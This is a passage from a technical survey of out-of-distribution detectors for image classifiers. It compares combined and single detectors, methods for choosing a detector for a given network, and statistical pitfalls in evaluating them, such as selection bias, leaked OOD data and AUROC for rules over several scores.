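| Energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 | 80.6 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 81.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 83.6 |
| NNGuide | 81.5 | 79.0 | 85.9 | 80.0 | 88.8 | 83.0 |
| ComboOOD | 87.7 | 85.1 | 76.7 | 71.2 | 81.7 | 80.5 |
| CORE | 82.1 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 84.9 |
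| ComboOOD, all training images | 87.7 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 83.7 | 89.9 | 85.8 |
| CORE, all training images | 82.1 | 80.8 | 87.5 | 85.1 | 91.0 | 85.3 |

With few ImageNet images, CORE has the best average of the 17 detectors in the study, 1.3 points ahead of the best single detector, Mahalanobis++. CORE's two component scores average 80.6% and 81.3% separately, and their sum beats both on every network, so the two parts of the feature vector carry different information.

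With all the training images, ComboOOD has a higher average and a higher minimum than CORE. Using the full set also removes most of what Yang and colleagues describe as a catastrophic drop in its results on ImageNet transformers. CORE's advantage is that it needs little data and memory. On ImageNet, it stores about 8 megabytes, while a nearest-neighbor index over the full training set takes about 10 gigabytes.

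The evidence that shared features cause joint failures is mixed. In a test with ResNet-18 and SVHN, NNGuide's energy and neighbor scores had a correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.30 for CORE's two scores, which supports the argument. But the correlation for ComboOOD was −0.06. Yang and colleagues dismiss this figure because ComboOOD's Mahalanobis score was no better than guessing and so added only noise. That cannot be the whole explanation, because ComboOOD's AUROC on SVHN was 97.9%, while the ordinary nearest-neighbor detector reached only 85.8%, and added noise would not produce that improvement. Yang and colleagues also mention a rival that needs access to every activation layer, apparently ComboOOD. If so, it may do well because it uses more of the network.

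Scores computed from perpendicular parts of a vector also may not fail independently. Energy depends on the logits of all classes, and $h_\perp$ can affect every logit except that of the predicted class, so energy can depend on $h_\perp$ too. The correlation between CORE's scores was 0.30 in one test and 0.40 in another, which is low but not zero.

Adding two scores can miss an image when only one is abnormal, because the other can offset it, although Yang and colleagues say that the sum raises an alarm when either is abnormal. They also tried a rule closer to that description, which uses whichever score is more abnormal. It averaged 83.8%, 1.1 points below the sum. The sum did better on all five networks, which suggests that their OOD images often made both scores somewhat abnormal.

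### Weights that change with the input

A fixed average gives each detector the same weight on every image. In TriScore, Gursoy and Mansard instead give more weight to whichever score is most extreme for that image. The three scores are an energy score, the size of the smallest feature change that would alter the predicted class, and how much the output changes when the image is flipped or cropped.

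For each standardized score $z_j$, the method computes how far it exceeds a high ID quantile $\kappa_j$ and turns the excesses into weights:

$$r_j = \max(0,\, z_j - \kappa_j), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{r_j/0.6}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/0.6}}, \qquad s(x) = \sum_j w_j z_j$$

The quantile is the 90th percentile for energy and the 70th for the other two. If no score exceeds its quantile, the weights are equal and the combined score is an ordinary average. Suppose the standardized energy is 4 and the other scores are 0, as in the first made-up input. With normally distributed scores, energy gets about 98% of the weight, and the combined score is 3.9 instead of the ordinary average of 1.3.

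The variable weights help mainly against adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs. TriScore's AUROC, averaged over four networks and ten kinds of attack, is 65.8%, compared with 61.9% for an equal-weight average of the same scores. On ordinary OOD datasets, equal weights do slightly better (82.9% versus 82.7%).

In a comparison with 15 single detectors, TriScore has the highest average AUROC under attack on all four networks, beating the runner-up by 0.5 to 1.7 points. On ordinary OOD data, seven of the single detectors do better, the best by more than four points. TriScore also fails against attackers who target the detector itself.

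The evidence for the weighting rule is not very strong. The score for changes in the features, used alone, averages 59.5% AUROC under attack in one of Gursoy and Mansard's comparisons and 63.2% in another. This unexplained gap is almost as large as the gain from variable weights. On ResNet-50, that score alone also does better than the full combination.

Gursoy and Mansard also combined existing detectors in groups of three, which gives some evidence about what to combine. GEN, the softmax baseline and GradNorm together average 63.2% under attack. Replacing GradNorm with nearest neighbors raises the average to 66.8%, above TriScore's 65.8%. All three detectors in the first group depend on the classifier's output or its gradient, whereas nearest neighbors uses distances between features. But nearest neighbors also performs better than GradNorm on these images, so the different source of information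 may explain only part of the gain. The nearest-neighbor detector is also slow, taking nearly six times as long as TriScore in a timing test on CIFAR-10.

An engineer with examples of OOD data can also train a model to merge the scores. Novello and colleagues note that COOD (2024), a combined detector for species recognition, does this with a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Such training does not always work well. Gursoy and Mansard fitted a logistic regression on half of the OOD data and tested it on the other half, where it averaged only 63.4%.

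### Information from other layers and networks

Detectors can differ more if they use different layers of a network. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) computes an average feature vector for each class at several layers. For a new image, it finds the highest cosine similarity to any class average at each layer, then averages these similarities with equal weights. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this gives an average AUROC of 95.0%, compared with 91.7% for NNGuide and 92.7% for ESOOD, an older detector that also uses several layers.

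The result depends on the network. On RegNet, another convolutional network, the method is 3.5 points behind ReAct, which does poorly on the ResNet-50 in the same study. These comparisons change both the formula and the layers, so they do not isolate the value of the extra layers. The test by Haroush and colleagues, which compared all layers with a single one, is clearer evidence.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, add information from outside the original classifier. For German traffic signs, they train three networks to predict the type, color and shape of a sign, and check the predictions against rules such as "a stop sign is a red octagon". Each rule has a weight learned from ID data. Their combined score is

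$$s(x) = -q(x)\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(x),$$

where $\varphi_i(x)$ is 1 if the input satisfies rule $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $q(x)$ is an estimate of the share of ID inputs that an ordinary detector would score at least as high. With positive weights, a broken rule or a small $q(x)$ moves the score up toward zero. A blue stop sign can therefore raise suspicion even if its features look ordinary, and the engineer can see which rule it broke.

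The rules alone have an AUROC of 86.2%. They improved all eight detectors in the traffic sign test, but the gain depended heavily on how well the detector already performed. SHE, which compares features with a stored pattern for each class, rose from 84.1% to 95.0%. An ensemble of networks, which had little room to improve, rose from 99.80% to 99.88%.

On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the rules describe attributes such as age and facial hair. Adding them to the energy detector raised its AUROC from 45.2% to 73.9%, but the rules alone had 84.1%. Five of the eight detectors, including energy, gave worse results when combined with the rules than the rules gave alone. The three that improved on the rules were Mahalanobis, ViM and the ensemble, which were also the three best detectors on their own. Adding a different source of information is therefore not enough if the detector ranks many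 OOD images as normal.

To test whether the gain depends on having separate networks, Kirchheim and Ortmeier then retrained the traffic sign models so that the predictions of type, color and shape all came from the same features. The AUROC of the rules alone fell from 86.2% to 53.6%, and adding the rules to the ensemble lowered its AUROC slightly, from 99.1% to 98.9%. They had expected this, because shared features can make the predictions go wrong together. If the network mistakes an unfamiliar object for a stop sign, it may also predict from the same features that the object is red and octagonal, and the input then breaks no rule.

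## Choosing a detector for each model instead of combining

Adding a detector can make a combination worse, and each extra detector takes computing time. If the best detector depends predictably on the network, an engineer could identify it and run only that one. The correlation between neural collapse and detector rankings suggests that the dependence is partly predictable.

### A shortlist from the geometry of the features

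Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier built a predictor that recommends detectors for a trained network and needs no OOD data for that network. It starts from eight measurements of the last layer:

- Three describe the class averages: how much their lengths vary, how much the angles between them vary, and how far those angles are from the widest equal spacing. With $C$ classes, that spacing gives every pair a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$.
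- Three describe the classifier's weight vectors in the same way.
- One compares the spread of features within classes with the spread between classes.
- One is the mismatch $d$ between weights and class averages defined earlier.

They rescale each measurement to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across networks with the same architecture. The eight rescaled numbers $z_1, \dots, z_8$ then go into a separate logistic regression for each detector $m$:

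$$p_m = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b_m - \sum_{j=1}^{8} \beta_{mj} z_j\right)}$$

Here $p_m$ estimates the probability that detector $m$ belongs to the leading group, the detectors statistically tied with the best. Every detector with $p_m \geq 0.5$ goes on the shortlist.

They fitted the constants $b_m$ and $\beta_{mj}$ using VGG-13 networks on which they had already run all 22 detectors. Each network supplied three training examples, one each for near-, mid- and far-OOD data. The three examples shared the same eight measurements, but each had its own leading group. A new network therefore gets a single shortlist for all three kinds of OOD data, and the engineer doesn't need to know which kind the network will encounter.

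Some of the fitted constants make geometric sense. CTM, which compares the angle of the features with the weights, is more likely to be shortlisted when weights and class averages align, and the reverse holds for fDBD. Other constants carry almost no information. For example, NNGuide's probability stays very close to 0.5 for every network tested, yet it is on 64% of the shortlists because that probability is often just above the cutoff.

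### Regret

Regret is the cost of a choice relative to the best detector in hindsight. For a shortlist $\hat{\mathcal C}$ drawn from the full set of detectors $\mathcal M$, it is

$$R = \min_{m \in \hat{\mathcal C}} A_m - \min_{m \in \mathcal M} A_m,$$

where $A_m$ is detector $m$'s average rate of accepted wrong answers, the same measure as in their comparison of detectors. Accepting an OOD input always counts as a wrong answer. All values of $A_m$ and $R$ below are in thousandths.

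In one example, a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-100 and the OOD images came from iSUN. Of the 22 detectors, CTM was the best, with an error of 175.9, and GradNorm was the worst, with 226.1. The shortlist of nine included CTM, so its regret was zero. But an engineer would not have known to pick CTM from the nine. The detector with the highest predicted probability was fDBD, which had a regret of 1.9. Picking at random from the nine would have given an average regret of 3.5, compared with 8.5 for picking at random from all 22.

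The table gives the average regret when Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier applied the VGG-13 predictor to ResNet-18 networks. CTM was the best of the fixed choices they compared.

| OOD data | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist of the same size | Always CTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

The predicted shortlist cuts regret by 55% to 80% relative to CTM. A random shortlist already cuts it by 30% to 61%, so much of the reduction comes from comparing the best of about eight detectors with a single one. Using the geometry to choose the shortlist lowers regret further, by 36% relative to the random shortlist on near- and mid-OOD data and by 65% on far-OOD data.

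The geometry is most useful for choosing among detectors that use the features. Among these, the predicted shortlist has a near-OOD regret of 1.76, compared with 8.59 for a random one. Among detectors that use only the output, the predicted shortlist is no better than a random one.

An engineer still has to choose one detector from the shortlist or combine several, and these regrets don't measure how well either option works. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest picking the detector that did best on the training networks, but note that this gives up the safety of having several. Rescaling is also impractical for someone with a single new network, because it requires a collection of networks with the same architecture.

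### Where the predictor stops working

The ResNet-18 test was also fairly close to the training conditions, since both architectures are convolutional and the ID and OOD datasets were the same. On 40 fine-tuned ViTs, random shortlists had lower regret than predicted ones on near-, mid- and far-OOD data. The gap was largest on far-OOD data, where regret was 1.03 for random shortlists and 3.43 for predicted ones.

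On 47 ImageNet networks, the predicted shortlist had an average regret of 1.05, compared with 4.64 for the best fixed detector but only 1.25 for a random shortlist. The predicted shortlist contained the best detector in 57% of cases, compared with an expected 37% for a random one, but this advantage had little effect on regret because several detectors were usually close to the best. Prediction helped more on 16 ResNet-50s trained with different recipes, where near-OOD regret was 0.30, compared with 1.03 for random shortlists.

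The predictor can recommend only detectors that did well on VGG-13, and different detectors often work better on other networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to fix this by training the predictor on ViTs, using three ID datasets and testing on the fourth. Average regret rose from 3.01 to 12.03. Most of the increase came from the version of CIFAR-100 with merged classes, for which the shortlists were often empty. An empty shortlist counts as if the engineer had picked the worst detector.

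### Choosing from descriptions of the data

*MetaOOD* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) selects a detector using past results and short written descriptions of the ID dataset, the OOD dataset and each detector. The description of CIFAR-10, for example, lists its ten kinds of object and the image size. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers. A set of decision trees, trained on past AUROCs, uses these numbers to predict how well each of 11 detectors will do on the new pair of datasets, and the system runs the one predicted to do best. The selection takes seconds.

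Their measurements show how much choosing a good detector can matter. The table averages AUROCs over five OOD datasets (SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O). Openmax measures how far an input's logits lie from those typical of each class and converts the distances into a probability that the input belongs to an unknown class. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

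| ID dataset | Openmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| ImageNet | 85.3% | 66.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.1% | 99.5% |

Always using Openmax gives an average of 85.7% over the three rows. Switching to Mahalanobis for Fashion-MNIST alone raises it to 88.1%.

On 24 test pairs, MetaOOD's choices had significantly higher AUROCs than those of each of the 11 alternatives. One alternative always used the detector with the best past average ($p = 0.018$). Another gave the descriptions to the language model GPT-4o mini, which consistently picked Openmax. The test pairs share only a few ID datasets, so they are not independent and the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

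MetaOOD needs a description of the OOD data, which an engineer may not have. It also uses no information about the network. Networks trained on the same images can have very different detector rankings, as the MixUp and CutMix experiments showed, but MetaOOD would recommend the same detector for all of them.

### Using one detector throughout

A simpler policy is to pick one detector that is rarely bad and use it on every network. Gram and fDBD are candidates, and Krumpl and colleagues found that GEN also lost very little on recipes more accurate than the original. But a detector that is steady across one group of networks may not be across another. CTM, the best fixed choice on the ResNet-18s, had an average regret of 7.82 on the ImageNet networks.

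An engineer can also adjust the features so that one detector works on more networks. Müller and Hein (2025) do this in *Mahalanobis++* for the Mahalanobis distance, which assumes that the features of every class form a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. In a space with about a thousand dimensions, nearly all vectors in such a cloud have a length close to $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu\rVert^2}$, where $\mu$ is the cloud's center and $\Sigma$ its covariance. But on a Swin transformer, they found that feature lengths varied far more than the Gaussian assumption implies, both within and between classes.

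Inputs with short feature vectors then got small Mahalanobis distances, whether they were ID or OOD, so the detector accepted many OOD images. This also explains some failures on very simple images. For example, a plain black picture activates the network only weakly, so its feature vector is short and the detector treats it as ID.

The repair is to scale every feature vector to length one, as the nearest-neighbor detector does, before computing the class averages, the covariance and the distances. It needs no retraining and has no settings to tune. Müller and Hein tested it on 17 sets of simple synthetic images. They set the threshold so that 95% of ID images passed, and counted a failure whenever the detector accepted at least 10% of a synthetic set. On the Swin transformer, the original distance failed 10 of the 17 tests and the repaired one failed none.

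The Mahalanobis++ paper also tested 44 ImageNet networks on five ordinary OOD datasets. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ID images, Mahalanobis++ accepted 34.9% of OOD images on average, compared with 42.5% for the original Mahalanobis method and 41.9% for ViM, the best method unrelated to Mahalanobis. By the paper's count, Mahalanobis++ was the best of 16 methods on 30 of the 44 networks.

The worst cases improved even more. On one ResNet-50, the original distance accepted 95.5% of OOD images while ASH accepted 40.6%, a gap of 54.9 points. Averaged over the five datasets, the repaired distance was never more than 3.9 points behind the best method on any network. The repair made results slightly worse on three networks, but two of these were ViTs whose feature lengths were already regular, so there was little to repair.

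Normalization is riskier for relative Mahalanobis. The normalized version, relative Mahalanobis++, did well on every network in the Fi-ImageNet-1k tests, but Müller and Hein found that normalization made relative Mahalanobis worse on three ResNets. On their standard ResNet-50, normalization raised the share of OOD images it accepted from 62.5% to 70.4%, while plain Mahalanobis accepted only 49.5%.

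Even with normalization, a detector's performance still depends heavily on the OOD data. Mahalanobis++ had the best average on a Swin transformer, but it accepted 62.0% of SSB-hard images, while the energy detector accepted 47.8%. Choosing the right detector for the network therefore does not protect against every kind of OOD input.

### Selecting compared with combining

The two approaches have different practical requirements.

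| | Selecting one detector | Combining several |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the OOD data | MetaOOD needs a description; the geometry-based predictor needs past OOD results from similar networks; Mahalanobis++ needs nothing | None for a fixed set and rule; example OOD images for a search over sets |
| Computing time per input | One detector | Every detector, though detectors on one network can share a pass |
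| ID calibration data | Enough for one threshold | The same for one merged score; more for separate tests |
| When the OOD data are a surprise | No backup if the chosen detector fails | Another detector may respond, but the others use up part of the false alarm budget |

Selection can also take a lot of preparation. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured 22 detectors on 280 VGG-13 networks before they could predict anything for a new network. After that, extracting the features and measuring their geometry takes only a few minutes per network.

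The only direct comparison among these studies favors selection. Qin and colleagues compared MetaOOD with averaging the scores of all 11 detectors, and the detectors it chose had higher AUROCs ($p < 0.0001$). They suggest that some detectors did badly on many datasets and pulled the average down. ODIN, for example, had an AUROC of only 47.2% with Fashion-MNIST as the ID data and iNaturalist as the OOD data.

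This is weak evidence against combining in general, because the average was crude. Qin and colleagues describe no step that puts the scores on a common scale, and without one, detectors with large raw scores would dominate. MetaOOD could also learn from past results, whereas the average gave no less weight to detectors that had done poorly. A fairer comparison would use the same past results to drop weak detectors before averaging. Qin and colleagues say a selective combination might do better, though they think building one from many detectors would take substantial resources.

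Other results suggest that combining detectors can outperform even perfect selection of a single one. In experiments by Novello and colleagues, combinations beat the best single detector for each benchmark by about one to two AUROC points on average. Their search used OOD images to choose which detectors to combine, but picking the best single detector for each benchmark also requires hindsight.

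Choosing the wrong detector does the most harm when the OOD data are unexpected. In the earlier model where only one of three detectors responds, using a single detector is better than combining them only if the engineer is more than about 81% sure it is the one that responds. The geometry-based predictor probably isn't that reliable on ImageNet, where its shortlist of about eight detectors contained the best one only 57% of the time. This comparison is rough because a detector that isn't the best may still respond well.

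An engineer could also use the geometry to discard unpromising detectors and combine the rest. In the same model, cutting ten detectors to three while keeping the one that responds would raise the detection rate from about 49% to 65.5%. None of these studies tested a combination chosen this way.

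## Why combined detectors are hard to evaluate fairly

An engineer can easily overestimate how well a combination of detectors works. There are many combinations to try, benchmarks often supply the OOD data in advance, and AUROC doesn't directly apply to a rule that uses several scores. Most of these problems affect single detectors too, but combining detectors adds choices, and each choice can accidentally favor the combination.

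### Picking the best of many combinations

Novello and colleagues compared 378 pairs of detectors. If all the pairs were equally good, and each measured AUROC had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest of the 378 errors would average about 2.95 standard deviations above zero. The top-scoring pair would therefore look about 1.5 points better than it is, on average. A standard deviation of 0.5 points is realistic, because an AUROC near 90% has a standard error of about that size when there are 2,000 images in each group.

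In practice the pairs' errors are not independent, because each detector appears in 27 pairs. If a pair's error came equally and only from its two detectors, the winner would be the pair with the two luckiest of the 28 detectors, and the bias would be about 1.3 points. The pairs also share the same test images. An error common to all pairs cannot change which one wins, so if half of the error variance were common, the bias would fall to about 0.9 points.

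Measuring the winning detector again on images that weren't used to choose it corrects for selection bias. Novello and colleagues did this, which matters because they also tried four voting rules, six copulas and three distributions for the individual scores. A reader can still reintroduce the bias by quoting only the best of their twelve results for a benchmark. If the results had independent errors of 0.5 points, the highest of twelve equally good ones would overstate performance by about 0.8 points.

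### Knowing the OOD data in advance

Testing on fresh images from the same OOD dataset removes the effect of luck, but it still assumes that the deployed system will meet the same kind of OOD input. For example, an engineer who chooses detectors on half of the SVHN house-number images and tests them on the other half is assuming that the system will meet house numbers.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much this assumption inflates results. They fitted detectors in two ways and tested both on the same images. In the first, the detector learned from half of an OOD dataset and was tested on the other half. In the second, it learned only from the benchmark's other OOD datasets. They used 11 public ImageNet networks and six architectures they trained on CIFAR-100 with three seeds each.

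The table gives average AUROCs in percent. The first row is for a fixed formula that uses an input's distances to the classes and needs no fitting.

| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, dataset held out | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
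| Weighted sum of 13 scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Neural network on the 13 scores | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| Weighted sum of all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

The weighted sum of 13 scores is the closest to an ordinary combined detector. On CIFAR-100, it seems to beat the fixed formula by 4.4 points, but it is 0.4 points worse when that dataset is held out. On ImageNet, about a third of its 3.0-point gain remains when that dataset is held out.

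The number of fitted parameters explains little of this. The neural network has about 140,000 parameters and loses 3.5 points on ImageNet when the dataset is held out, while the weighted sum of all features has only about a thousand and loses 7.3. It matters more whether the inputs to the fit reveal which class an image resembles. Lee and Kang tested this by fitting the same class distances twice, once in a fixed order of classes and once sorted by size, which hides the classes. On ImageNet the loss was 8.3 points with the classes visible and 3.1 with them hidden. When the classes are visible, a fit can learn details such as that the images in one plant collection lie near a particular flower class, which doesn't help with other OOD data.

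They also derived a formula for the loss. Let $\Delta_t$ be the shift from the average ID input to the average input of OOD dataset $t$, and let $\theta_t$ be the angle between that shift and the average shift of the other OOD datasets. For a weighted sum, the loss in separation is

$$\lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t),$$

where separation means the difference in average score divided by the score's standard deviation. (Lengths and angles here take the covariance of the inputs into account.) If all OOD datasets lie in the same direction from the ID data, the angle is zero and nothing is lost. For the 13 scores on ImageNet, the average length was 1.61 and the average cosine 0.891, which gives a loss of about 0.18. For 13 random combinations of features, the values were 0.55 and 0.403, which gives 0.33. Across 274 cases, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the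 measured losses.

Lee and Kang apply this criticism to several methods, including the combined detectors of Novello and colleagues and of Magesh and colleagues, but it seems to apply only partly to these two. Both groups fit their rules on ID data alone, and Novello and colleagues use OOD images only to choose the detectors. Most of those detectors, such as energy, treat all classes alike, so choosing among them is less likely to exploit a particular dataset.

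Novello and colleagues' results with substitute OOD data suggest that the effect of searching with real OOD images is still substantial. Averaged over their three ID datasets and all twelve combinations of merging rule and search, the gain over the best single detector on far-OOD images was 2.5 points when the search used real OOD images. The gain was only 0.75 points when the shortlist came from substitute images, even though real OOD images were still used to make the final pick. On near-OOD images, the gain fell only from 0.9 to 0.7 points.

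OpenOOD's validation rules are a compromise between these two approaches. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet for tuning, and none of those classes appears in the test. For the ImageNet benchmarks, they set aside 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. They also keep the classes of OOD training images out of the test, because the two overlapped in the first version of OpenOOD, which made the task an easy case of ordinary classification.

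These rules keep the classes apart, but validation and test images can still come from the same source. Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O supply both, so a detector tuned on the validation set could still benefit from a dataset's typical resolution or style. This risk appears small for very simple tuning. When Lee and Kang chose one constant on OpenOOD's validation data, AUROC on the test datasets was within 0.02 points of what they got by holding out each dataset. A search over hundreds of combinations has more freedom to exploit such similarities, and Lee and Kang did not test one under these rules.

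### Holding out a whole type of shift

The idea of testing on an unseen OOD dataset is older than most of the detectors. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) proposed a test with three datasets, in which the detector learns from an ID dataset and one OOD dataset and is then tested with a different OOD dataset. They averaged the accuracy over 308 such combinations, using equal numbers of ID and OOD images so that guessing gives 50%.

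An ordinary network trained to distinguish the ID images from those in the first OOD dataset was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its accuracy fell to 68% on the third. In general, the more freedom a method had to adapt to the first OOD dataset, the more the usual test overestimated its accuracy. ODIN did best on the more complex images, but its accuracy was still below 80% on average.

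Part of such a drop can come from the threshold. Shafaei and colleagues set each method's threshold on the first OOD dataset, and a threshold that suits one kind of image may be too strict for another, even if the detector still ranks most OOD images above ID ones. AUROC would not show this failure.

Holding out one dataset is not always enough to test an unfamiliar type of shift. MNIST and SVHN both consist of digits, so an engineer who holds out one should hold out the other too. When it is less obvious which datasets belong together, the engineer could measure how similar they are, for example with the CLIP distances that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used for their near, mid and far groups. Three versions of CLIP largely agreed on the order of the datasets. But two datasets can be equally far from the ID data in different directions, so the engineer would also need the distances between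 the OOD datasets. CLIP may also miss small differences that matter in practice, such as a scratch on a machine part.

The result of a held-out test also depends on how many types of OOD data remain for choosing the combination. Lee and Kang found that holding out a dataset hurt performance less as they added more datasets to the fit, and this effect was still shrinking when they had no more to add. A test based on three OOD datasets may therefore underestimate how well a combination would work for an engineer who has collected twenty.

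### The single detector used for comparison

A combination should beat the best single detector that an engineer could have picked, so a fair comparison depends on how the researcher selects each. Picking the combination on validation data but the single detector on test data favors the single detector. The comparison favors the combination if the researcher fixes one single detector in advance and searches over combinations.

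For each benchmark, Novello and colleagues use the top detector in their full results table as the baseline. Picking it with validation data instead would probably have changed little. On CIFAR-100 far-OOD, for example, Gram leads by 2.5 points, so they would almost certainly have picked it anyway. On ImageNet-200 far-OOD, the second-best detector trails by only 0.01 points, so picking it would have barely changed the baseline.

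The tuning by Novello and colleagues is more questionable. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, they report an AUROC of 26.9% for energy with ASH, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 75.3% for ASH with the same type of network. The settings probably differ. The low score doesn't affect the CIFAR-10 baseline, since other detectors do much better there, but a low ASH score may affect the baseline on ImageNet-200 far-OOD. There, Novello and colleagues report 87.5% for energy with ASH and use a baseline of 93.0%, while Zhang and colleagues measured 93.9% for ASH. Against 93.9%, the average gain of the combinations would be 1.1 points instead of 2.0. This estimate is rough because the networks may differ.

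The comparison would be fairer if single detectors got as many trials as pairs. Testing all 378 pairs of 28 detectors takes as many trials as testing each detector at 13 or 14 settings. Another remedy is to give the baselines an advantage. Lee and Kang tuned four of their baselines on the test data, so poor tuning cannot explain a win over those four.

Evaluators should compare a combination of five networks with a single network that takes about as long to run, since a larger network might improve detection by itself.

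### False alarms and AUROC for several scores

Detection rates are comparable only at the same total false alarm rate. This is easy to get wrong with a vote, because it is natural to set each detector's false alarm rate separately. With two detectors, the majority vote of Novello and colleagues flags an input if either detector does, so the total false alarm rate can be up to double the rate set for each.

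AUROC is also harder to apply to combined detectors. With a single score, moving the threshold traces out the whole ROC curve. A rule over several scores instead divides the possible score combinations into those it accepts and those it flags. Each such division has one false alarm rate and one detection rate, so it gives a single point rather than a curve.

To get an ROC curve, the researcher has to choose nested acceptance regions $R_t$ that shrink as a setting $t$ increases, so that an input outside one region is also outside every smaller one. Each $t$ gives a point on the curve, and the area under the curve is the AUROC. Choosing these regions amounts to defining a single combined score, which is higher the sooner an input falls outside the shrinking region.

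Novello and colleagues use a different family for each merging rule. They raise every detector's false alarm rate together for the vote, lower the cutoff on the estimated joint distribution for the copula, and use nested regions around the less extreme ID scores for the optimal transport method. Comparing these rules by AUROC therefore also compares the families.

The AUROC of a combined detector can depend a lot on the family of threshold settings used to compute it, even when two families contain the same rule. Suppose two independent scores are standard normal on ID data, and an input is flagged if either score exceeds 1.96. The false alarm rate is then 4.9%. If the OOD data raise only the second score, by 3, the rule detects 85% of them. Moving both thresholds together gives an AUROC of 97.1%, while keeping the second at 1.96 and moving only the first gives 91.3%. An engineer who wants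 both thresholds at 1.96 would get the same detector from either family.

It is therefore safer to report the detection rate at the total false alarm rate the engineer intends to use. AUROC is still a useful summary if the researcher states the family and uses a sensible one.

### Averages and worst cases

People combine detectors mainly to avoid bad failures, which an average can hide. Suppose one detector catches 99% of each of nine kinds of OOD input and none of the tenth, while a combination catches 88% of every kind. The single detector has the higher average, 89.1% against 88%, but it would be a poor choice for someone who can't rule out the tenth kind.

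Averages also depend on how researchers weight the datasets. They can average over all OOD datasets at once, or average the near and far groups separately and then take the mean of the two. The CIFAR-100 benchmark has two near-OOD and four far-OOD datasets, so the second method gives each near-OOD dataset twice the weight of a far-OOD one. Lee and Kang found that this choice alone moved some CIFAR-100 results by more than one AUROC point, which is at least as large as many of the gains from combining detectors.

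Reporting the lowest result as well would help, but measurement error biases that result downward. If a detector's true AUROC is 90% on each of ten datasets and each measurement has an error of one point, the lowest of the ten will be about 88.5% on average. Adding datasets lowers it further, so worst cases are comparable only between methods tested on the same datasets. Reporting the result for every dataset also lets readers see whether one unusual dataset determines the outcome.

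### Repeated runs and rank tests

The best detector often leads the second-best by only a small margin. Szyc and colleagues list the top two detectors on eight benchmarks from the first version of OpenOOD, and the gap is below one AUROC point on six. Retraining a network can change some detectors' scores by far more than that, so they recommend using several training runs and reporting confidence intervals instead of single figures.

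A combined detector and the detector it is compared with run on the same network, so it makes sense to take the difference in AUROC on each network and then average the differences. If both AUROCs vary between networks with a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of 0.95, the average difference over five networks has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Testing each method on its own five networks would raise the standard error to 1.9 points.

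With many detectors and datasets, researchers often compare ranks instead, because a gap of two points may be small on one dataset and large on another. The Friedman test, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use, ranks the $k$ detectors separately in each of $N$ test conditions and asks whether their average ranks $\bar R_j$ differ more than chance would explain:

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(\bar R_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

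For example, three detectors with average ranks of 1.4, 2.1 and 2.5 over ten conditions give a value of 6.2. The 5% cutoff is 5.99 by the usual approximation, so there is some evidence that the detectors differ.

The Friedman test doesn't show which detectors differ, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare them in pairs with Conover's test and look for groups in which no pair differs significantly. With 22 detectors there are 231 pairs, so about 12 would appear to differ at the 5% level even if all the detectors were equally good. When they applied Holm's correction for this, every leading group kept all its members, but some may have gained new ones. We can therefore be fairly confident that a detector in a leading group belongs there, but less confident that one left out is worse.

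Rank tests have two weaknesses that matter for combined detectors. They assume that the test conditions are independent, but six OOD datasets tested on one network share any peculiarity of that network. They also ignore the size of a win. A detector that wins narrowly on 18 datasets and fails completely on two will do well in a rank test, though combining detectors should prevent such failures. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note a similar problem with the Wilcoxon test they use to compare regrets: a method that loses rarely but heavily can pass despite having the higher average regret. It is therefore best to report worst-case results alongside rank tests.

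### Finite calibration data

The false alarm rates behind an AUROC are estimates from a limited number of ID images. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, propose a cautious version of AUROC that allows for this. They replace the measured false alarm rate at each threshold with an upper bound, $\widehat{\text{FPR}}^+$, which satisfies

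$$P\left(\text{FPR}(\lambda) \leq \widehat{\text{FPR}}^+(\lambda) \text{ for every threshold } \lambda\right) \geq 1-\delta,$$

and then compute the area under the new curve. The bounds come from the work of Bates and colleagues on conformal p-values.

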